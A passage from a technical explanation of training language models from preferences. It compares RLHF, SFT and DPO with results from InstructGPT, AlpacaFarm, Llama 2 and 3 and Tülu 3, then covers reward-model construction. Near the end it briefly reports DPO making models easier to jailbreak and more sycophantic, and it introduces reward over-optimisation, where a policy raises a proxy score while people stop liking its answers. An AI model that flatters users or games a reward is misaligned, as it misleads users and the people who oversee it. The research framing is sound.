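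InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with the SFT model. At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and to GPT-3 with the example prompt in 71%. Those two figures are less useful for judging what RLHF adds to SFT because they compare the full pipeline with a model that had no fine-tuning.

That SFT model was a reasonable baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations because people preferred its answers, even though its predictions of held-out answers began to worsen after the first pass. They also chose the final version by its reward-model score, so it had benefited a little from the comparisons. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts that resembled customers'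 requests, so a larger set of demonstrations does not help if it covers the wrong tasks.

The researchers also checked whether the result depended on their choice of labelers or prompts. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had preferences similar to the original group's, so the models had not merely learned that group's tastes. The result held on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3.

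InstructGPT still had faults, some of which probably came from the comparisons. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

RLHF also made the models worse at some things. After PPO, scores fell below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible continuation, and on translation from French to English. The researchers called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term to the objective:

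average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average of ln π(text) over pretraining text

The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues called this version PPO-ptx and used it for the models they named InstructGPT. It reduced the performance losses on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while labelers liked the responses about as much as before. The models still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

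### Comparisons against more demonstrations

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model shows that RLHF improved a model that had already been through SFT, but not that RLHF was the best use of the additional effort. The full pipeline used rankings on 33,000 prompts, data the SFT model did not have, and its final stage used about twelve times as much computing as SFT. The natural comparison would be with an SFT model trained on the extra demonstrations that the same labelers could have written in the time they spent ranking, but Ouyang and colleagues did not include one.

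In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to this test. Starting from LLaMA 7B, they fine-tuned one model on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset of instructions with answers, and another on all 52,000. Crowd workers then compared pairs of the first model's responses to 10,000 further instructions, and the researchers used these comparisons in several ways. In the final evaluation, people compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's DaVinci003.

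| Training of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against DaVinci003, human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on the preferred response in each pair | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on the samples with the highest reward | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then picking the best of 1,024 samples by reward | 50.7% |
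| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 demonstrations, in line with the case for SFT. Adding another 42,000 lowered the win rate slightly, though the drop is probably noise. Adding 10,000 comparisons and PPO instead raised the win rate by 11 points. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. When the researchers continued SFT on the responses people had preferred, the win rate fell, so the gain from PPO can't have come just from showing the model more good answers.

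This is good evidence that comparisons can still help after more demonstrations of the same kind have stopped helping. But Dubois and colleagues did not match the costs, and PPO also used 20,000 instructions without answers. Alpaca's demonstration answers came from DaVinci003, so a model that copied them perfectly would only match the model it was compared against. Better answers might have kept helping. PPO also more than doubled the average length of responses, from 278 characters, and the crowd workers tended to prefer longer ones, so some of the 11 points may reflect length.

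In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with up to 20,000 examples, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the total grew beyond that, so did the share of comparisons in the best mixture. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

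Dropping SFT entirely worked badly, especially in maths, where the base model often gave an answer with no reasoning. Using less than a tenth of the examples for SFT largely fixed this and raised maths results by 15 to 20%. LIMA used a thousand examples, which is close to the amount at which comparisons start to become the better choice in these experiments, so both sides of the dispute may be right about different amounts of data.

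Counting each demonstration and each comparison as one example probably understates the value of comparisons, which tend to be cheaper. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce their maths data, a demonstration cost about 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11. They trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than RLHF. DPO adjusts the policy directly and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Some of the comparisons came from models, although Stiennon and colleagues had collected the summarisation set from people. The experiments support buying comparisons, whether or not a developer uses them for reinforcement learning.

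### Meta's change of mind

Meta's experience with Llama 2 is a different kind of evidence, because Meta was spending its own money and had expected to spend it differently. Many of the researchers initially preferred supervised annotation for its denser signal and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable and rather obscure. They started SFT with public datasets but found many of the examples poor or too similar. Results improved when they set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand high-quality ones from their own vendors, a finding they considered similar to LIMA's. They stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations.

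Meta put its annotation effort into comparisons partly because of a check of 180 examples, which showed, to the team's surprise, that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Scialom, who was responsible for an annotation budget of millions of dollars, recalled on Latent Space that he had planned to buy another 100,000 demonstrations, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. Within weeks, he said, the model was writing better answers than the annotators most of the time. He wondered whether the annotators were bad, but after looking at their work he decided that the model was good. If he was right, training on more of their demonstrations would have taught the model to imitate answers worse than its own. Meta eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons.

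*Llama 2* attributes the success of RLHF partly to "its cost and time effectiveness". The researchers argue that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, so an SFT model learns to imitate their worst answers as well as their best, and can't write better than the best annotators. They think annotators are more consistent when comparing two answers. The reward model then quickly learns to give poor answers low scores, and the policy can find good answers that no annotator would have written.

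The argument is sensible, but Meta published no prices to support it. It collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration, so it spent more on comparisons in total unless a demonstration cost more than 50 times as much as a comparison. The evidence on consistency is mixed. When three people evaluated the same pairs of responses for helpfulness, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect. In a human evaluation that included no coding or reasoning prompts, the final 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as ChatGPT, winning 36% of the time and tying 31.5%.

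Reinforcement learning in the narrow sense also contributed less to Meta's results than the term RLHF suggests. Meta trained five successive versions of the model with RLHF. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the reward model chose the samples for fine-tuning, and it added PPO afterwards. Much of the improvement therefore came from human comparisons applied through the ordinary SFT loss.

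By 2024 Scialom favored preference annotation more strongly. When the hosts asked how he would divide the credit between supervised and preference annotation, he replied "100% to RLHF". But he added that SFT still had to come first, and that Llama 2 had needed about 10,000 demonstrations for it. For Llama 3, Meta kept the SFT stage but generated nearly all the answers with Llama 2 instead of paying people to write them, because Scialom expected people to write worse ones.

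Scialom had thought code might be an exception, because a skilled person can write a correct program and its correctness can be checked. But he said that in practice comparisons were cheaper and easier to scale, and generally gave better results even for code. Comparisons help less when both responses are bad. Meta's annotators on Llama 3 then edited the better response until it was right, which turned the comparison into a demonstration.

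### Human comparisons against AI comparisons

If judging is easier than writing for people, it may be easier for models too, and model comparisons cost a small fraction of what human ones do. Dubois and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They ran PPO on comparisons made by GPT-4 instead of crowd workers, and human judges preferred the resulting model to DaVinci003 50% of the time. The judges preferred the model trained on human comparisons 55% of the time, and the SFT model 44%. GPT-4's comparisons thus gave about half of the improvement that human comparisons did.

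In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30. A synthetic comparison, in which one open model generated two responses and another judged them, cost one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO.

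At every budget tested with both kinds of data, synthetic comparisons did at least as well as human ones. The benefit of synthetic comparisons levelled off after a few hundred dollars, while human comparisons kept improving the models. On helpfulness, human comparisons beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, they never matched the synthetic ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a few hundred human comparisons cut its summarisation win rate from 41% to about 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

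The estimate of $1.30 may be too high, since Dubois and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison. At that price the 10,000 human comparisons would have cost $3,000, still several times the cost of the synthetic data. A more serious problem is that the two kinds of data differed in more than who judged them. The human comparisons came from existing public datasets, including the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, while the synthetic pairs contained responses from a much newer model. A language model also judged the final results, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the model that labelled the training data. The judge model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

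Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because collecting comparisons from scratch is so much work. The equal-cost results support that choice when money is short and a capable judge model is available. The case for paying for human comparisons is stronger when a developer can afford tens of thousands of them, or has to meet a standard that existing models judge badly.

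## The case for learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence that comparisons help comes from models that learned from them with little or no reinforcement learning. Meta trained most versions of its Llama 2 chat model by rejection sampling alone, and Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter ran their budget experiments with DPO. These results suggest that comparisons add something demonstrations lack, but that a model can learn from them without a reinforcement learning loop. If so, developers can get most of the benefit of RLHF at a cost closer to that of SFT.

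### Deriving DPO from the RLHF solution

RLHF starts with a reward for each response and looks for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the problem round and asked which rewards would make a given policy the best one. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, given in the first section, answers this:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

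r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute because it depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to one response. The second term contains Z, which is impractical to compute.

Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

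where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A and B are responses to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it:

r_A − r_B = β ln [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β ln [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]

The policy's own probabilities therefore predict which response people will prefer, and training can adjust them until the predictions fit the recorded comparisons. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

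loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Developers fit a reward model with the same loss, using the reward model's scores in place of DPO's two log-ratios. DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no text during training.

The three-response example from the first section gives a way to check the algebra:

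| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After RLHF with β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| ln (after / starting) | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Reward from comparisons | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each log-ratio is below the corresponding reward by ln Z, which is 1.03 because Z was 2.79. The log-ratios of A and C therefore differ by 2, as their rewards do, and σ(2) is 0.88, the share of people who prefer C to A. A policy with the RLHF probabilities thus predicts the comparisons as well as any policy can, so DPO should arrive at the same policy as RLHF. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the policy predicts 50% for every pair.

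Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. Any reward function is equivalent to one that some policy's log-ratios can express, meaning that the two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

A DPO training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights both changes by β times the probability that the policy currently assigns to the rejected response being better. That probability is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.12 when the preferred response leads by two points of implicit reward, and is 0.88 when it trails by two. The step therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. SFT on the preferred responses would only raise their log-probability, with full weight on every example. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting from DPO's two changes,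 the model could degenerate into nonsense.

### How DPO compared with PPO at first

DPO did well in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had already been through SFT. They trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57%. People who compared the two models' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Further SFT on the preferred summary in each pair hardly improved the original SFT model. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

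In another test, GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone, with an automatic classifier in place of human judgement. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. Both methods are meant to maximise the same objective, so this result suggests that PPO was failing to do so.

The PPO models may have been weak baselines, though. People preferred the plain SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO had only a small lead. For a third task, helpful dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than an untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO. Results from later experiments that compare DPO with better-tuned online methods are less favourable to DPO.

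### Rejection sampling

The other way to avoid the loop is rejection sampling, which uses the reward model only to choose the samples for SFT.

Suppose a developer draws four responses from the three-response model and keeps the best. The kept response is C 59% of the time, B 35% and A 6%. SFT then moves the model toward those shares, which are close to the RLHF target of 53%, 29% and 18% at β = 1. With ten draws, C's share rises to 89%. The number of draws therefore works much like β in that it controls how far the model moves from where it started, with more draws moving it further. Like RLHF, the method depends on what the model already writes, and ten draws will include a one-in-a-thousand answer only about 1% of the time.

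*Llama 2* says rejection sampling differs from PPO in breadth, because it explores many responses to each prompt while PPO generates only one. But rejection sampling draws all of them from the model at the start of the round, while PPO updates the policy as it goes. Meta sampled only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the selected responses, so the procedure also served as distillation.

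A single round may not achieve much, and in the AlpacaFarm experiments it helped far less than PPO. Meta got better results by repeating the procedure with new comparisons and a better reward model each time.

### Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta combined rejection sampling with DPO and used no reinforcement learning loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cycle that Meta ran six times. Annotators held conversations with the current models and at each turn compared two responses from different models. They rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and could then edit the preferred response to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For each prompt, the best available model generated 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model selected one. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model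 on these selections along with other, mostly synthetic, examples. It then applied DPO, mainly to the latest comparisons, leaving out pairs of similar quality. The resulting models produced the responses for the next round.

Meta said it avoided PPO partly because it wanted a procedure simple enough to scale to 405 billion parameters, and wrote that reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". Its researchers also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. They gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much effort they put into the PPO runs. Still, Meta had used PPO in Llama 2 and had the resources to use it again, so its decision is more informative than a small laboratory's would be.

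Llama 3 is a good example of human feedback without reinforcement learning, since people made the comparisons used for both the reward model and DPO. It is less clear evidence that DPO alone is enough, because Meta still trained a reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, and still had the model generate new responses for scoring. This process resembles a slow version of RLHF, with training data updated to reflect the current policy six times instead of at every step. Some of the data also had nothing to do with preferences. For example, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers did not help until Meta checked them with automatic tests.

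### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 shows the contribution of DPO more directly, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model from each stage. The institute ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the 8-billion-parameter versions from the first two stages on the same eleven benchmarks, including these:

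| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate) | 12.2 | 32.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 63.0 |

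The largest gain was in chat, where a language model judges the responses. Maths scores also rose by 8 to 11 points, and a pleasant style doesn't help in maths, so DPO evidently improved more than presentation.

To make these comparisons, the institute collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, score them for roughly $10,000. The preferred responses often came from models much stronger than the one in training. The model may therefore have improved simply by learning to copy the better responses, which SFT could also have taught it to do, rather than by learning from the contrast between the two responses in each pair.

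### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues separated these explanations by choosing preferred responses that were no better than what the model could already write. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems. The preferred responses came from Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 75.7%, and the rejected ones came from Llama 3.2 1B, which solved 44.4%. Both Llama models answered general prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, and nobody judged which answer in each pair was better.

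| Further training of the student | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4% |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3% |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's | 81.5% |

SFT moved the student's score toward that of whichever teacher it copied, and copying the weaker one lowered its score by almost 30 points. DPO on the two sets of answers together raised the student's score above both teachers' scores and its own starting score. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference (delta) in quality between the two answers.

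In a simpler experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings when asked to include them. SFT on answers with three headings cut this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer beat a two-heading one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word made into its own heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, DPO hardly changed the original average. SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the demonstrations, while DPO kept moving it in the direction of the preferred answer, far beyond the number in either example.

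Geng and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this can work. In it, a classifier learns from two teachers' labels, and preference training moves this student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Even if both teachers are poor, the difference between them points on average toward the truth, because the better one is by definition closer to it. The teachers' errors also add noise, but this noise is mostly unrelated to the student's errors when the classifier has many parameters. With more than about 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten randomly chosen pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate can improve a student that is 80% accurate. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows only that the effect is possible in principle.

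At full scale, the researchers replaced the Tülu 3 comparisons with pairs of answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The student's average rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with GPT-4o's comparisons. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on about 80% of the pairs. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones helped more than SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues point out that the student had already been through SFT on very strong answers, which may have left little for more SFT to improve.

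These results weaken the assumption behind SFT that progress requires ever better examples. A demonstration helps only if it is better than what the model already does, but a comparison can help even when both responses are mediocre, provided that one is reliably better in a way that matters. This supports Scialom's account of Llama 2, in which annotators who wrote worse answers than the model could still improve it by choosing between answers. However, the preferences in delta learning came from a rule about model size, so the experiment did not test the particular value of human judgement.

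*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its next model family, describes applying the idea to a large model, using DPO on answers from Qwen3 32B paired with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers lowered the score on every test, probably because the model had already trained on better ones. DPO on the pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and programming, and adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards afterwards gave the best results overall. In *Research in the Wild* (2026), Geng and Lambert add that the SFT model with the lower scores sometimes became much better than the other after DPO. A developer who discards the weaker model after SFT may therefore lose the better starting point for DPO.

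*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, finds that the quality of the preferred response matters most. DPO gave almost the same results as SFT on the preferred responses alone when those responses were a fixed, high-quality set and the rejected ones were sampled from the model itself. Both findings may hold in different conditions. When the preferred responses are much better than the model's own, copying them could account for most of the gain, and when they are no better, the model can learn only from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues also found that quality mattered up to a point. Preferred answers from a model far weaker than the student gave smaller gains, but answers better than the student's own added little.

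Training on contrasts can also teach a model things that nobody intended. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the smaller Qwen 2.5 model. After the student learned to prefer the larger model's answers, its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 comparisons lowered it to 79.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in Olmo 3 7B, which agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO. The pairs chosen by model size contributed more to this increase than the pairs judged by a GPT model.

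### Where DPO goes wrong

The cancellation that makes DPO simple also causes its best-known fault. The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose people have compared A with C but never judged B. The RLHF probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 fit those comparisons perfectly, but so do 0.018 for A, 0.929 for B and 0.053 for C, because the log-ratios of A and C still differ by 2. C, the response people like best, has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.05, and nearly all the probability has gone to B. The RLHF objective would penalise this policy for its KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model, against 0.32 for the correct solution. The DPO loss has no KL term. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a policy minimises the DPO loss while producing responses that the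 reference model would never produce, and advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

Real models drift in this way, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell dramatically after DPO, and attributes this partly to pairs that resemble each other. When two responses share most of their content, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall when they paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter ones. Those were the only pairs of Qwen models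 that made the student worse. They suspect that both answers in each pair were far better than the student's own, so DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

For Llama 3, Meta added the SFT loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, which stops their probability from falling. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. The preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so the loss had been raising and lowering their probability at once, and the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

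DPO also tends to lengthen responses. Judges often favour longer answers, and a model trained on their choices learns to write them. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their pairs with GPT-4o's preferences, the student's answers were about 200 characters longer than with the size rule. The loss may make this worse because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can widen the gap. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, now a common correction. Length is a problem for RLHF too, as the AlpacaFarm results showed.

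The last fault is that the comparisons describe responses some model wrote before training began, so they cover less and less of what the policy writes as it changes. *3D-Properties* (2024) found that DPO worked best when both responses in a pair came from the model being trained. Pairing a correct solution from a dataset with the model's own wrong answer, a common practice in mathematics, was harmful. Delta learning shows that other models' responses can still be useful, but they may not correct the mistakes the policy develops during training.

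Iterative DPO addresses this by collecting fresh responses between rounds, as Meta did. In the version that *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a separate preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. This consistently beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset, but repeated generation and scoring take a lot of compute and bring back most of the steps DPO had removed. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that errors learned from noisy comparisons can also grow from round to round, because each round usually takes the last round's policy as its new reference model.

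*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends training on a fixed dataset, even where online methods do better, because it is considerably simpler. That argument is strongest for developers with small teams and budgets. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that leading developers have mostly stopped using DPO since DeepSeek-R1.

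## What building a reward model involves

PPO and rejection sampling need a reward model to score responses that nobody has compared, whereas DPO fits the policy directly to recorded comparisons. To build a reward model, developers choose prompts, sample responses, write instructions for labelers, collect rankings, train the model and test it on comparisons it has not seen. When the policy has changed enough, they repeat much of this work. The labeling is expensive, and the model only estimates what people prefer, so further training can exploit its errors.

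### Prompts, responses and instructions

Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so for InstructGPT Ouyang and colleagues first had labelers write prompts. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several example answers, and prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access. Customers then sent real prompts to early models trained on this material. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. They also put each user's prompts entirely in either the training or the test data, so a model could not score well on the test by learning a particular customer's habits.

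Next, one or more models write responses to the prompts. Lambert's textbook recommends using the current family of models, because each model has its own patterns and a reward model is more reliable on text similar to its training data. Comparisons of responses from other developers' models are easier to get but may not cover the mistakes the current models make.

The instructions to labelers define what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking training responses, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers cared about most. They chose this because prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in training required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. Labelers also had to guess what each customer wanted,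 and skipped prompts that were too unclear.

In *Lecture 8* (2026) of a course based on his textbook, Lambert says that people outside a lab normally don't see the instructions given to labelers. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but he recovered a copy. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour comes from what labelers were asked to reward or from the model's failure to learn it.

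### Rankings and their price

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, far more than labelers could have made with the same effort by judging one pair at a time.

The 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 separate ones, because they all concern the same responses and reflect one labeler's judgment. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was training on it up to eight times. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their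 losses. This also reduced computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

Labelers can also record how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but then reduced each rating to a preferred and a rejected response, as most developers do. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta used these ratings for Llama 2, requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was strong, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

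According to Lambert, a fairly small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. A typical contract runs for six weeks with a delivery each week, and the buyer may throw out much of the early data while the two sides settle the instructions. The buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers need to book labelers for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. They also need a working training pipeline before the first delivery. Without one, they can't find problems in time to correct them, and unused data becomes outdated as the models change.

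Before any discards, $500,000 would buy about 1.7 million comparisons at the 30 cents each that Dubois and colleagues paid, or about 385,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30. Reliable public prices for human-written demonstrations are harder to find, so the number that the same money would buy is uncertain.

### From a language model to a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its output layer converts the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with one that returns a single number:

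r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the list and w₁ to w_d are new weights, which start at small random values. In LLaMA 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer adds only 4,096 weights to a model with billions. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed fixed, fitting these weights would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' lists. In practice, training adjusts the whole network.

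The new layer produces a number at every token, but developers use only the one at the end-of-text token, where the model has read the whole response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, gives an example. For a summary that ended "leave me alone?", the model returned −4.63 at "leave", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so the reward was 0.65. The earlier numbers have no useful meaning, because the loss never applied to them.

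This makes the end-of-text token important, but it is easy to mishandle. Developers pad short texts with filler tokens to make all the texts in a batch the same length, and many use the end-of-text token as the filler. Because training ignores filler, the SFT model then never learns to produce the end-of-text token and often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. Huang and colleagues use a separate filler token for this reason.

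For one ranking of K responses, the loss is

loss = −average of ln σ(r_w − r_l) over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected response in a pair. As in DPO, pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect: one in which the preferred response trails by a point counts almost three times as much in the next update as one in which it leads by a point. Since only the gaps between scores matter, Ouyang and colleagues could shift them all until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

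"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion. The smaller reward model needed much less computing. Training one with 175 billion parameters could also be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model that PPO requires.

### What disagreement does to the signal

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained a model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of new labelers. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared.

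The reward model's accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may have been close to the highest possible, because the labelers themselves agreed on only 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally difficult, 73% agreement would mean that each labeler sided with the majority 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so a perfect model would also be right 84% of the time. If some pairs were obvious and labelers split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. The real limit lies between these two figures.

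Disagreement among labelers weakens the training signal more than it misdirects it. When 73% of labelers prefer response A to B, the loss is lowest if A scores one point higher than B. At β = 1, the RLHF target then multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7. If 95% preferred A, the ideal gap would be 2.9 points and the odds would be multiplied by 19. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gaps between scores, but averaging over many comparisons still shows which response labelers prefer.

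More data does not remove errors that labelers share, such as the factual mistakes that crowd workers missed in Gudibande and colleagues' study. Some disagreement also comes from different preferences, not error. If 60% of people like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones, a single score puts detailed answers slightly ahead, and the policy moves toward them for everyone.

### Over-optimisation

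Training can keep raising the reward model's score after people have stopped liking the responses more. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

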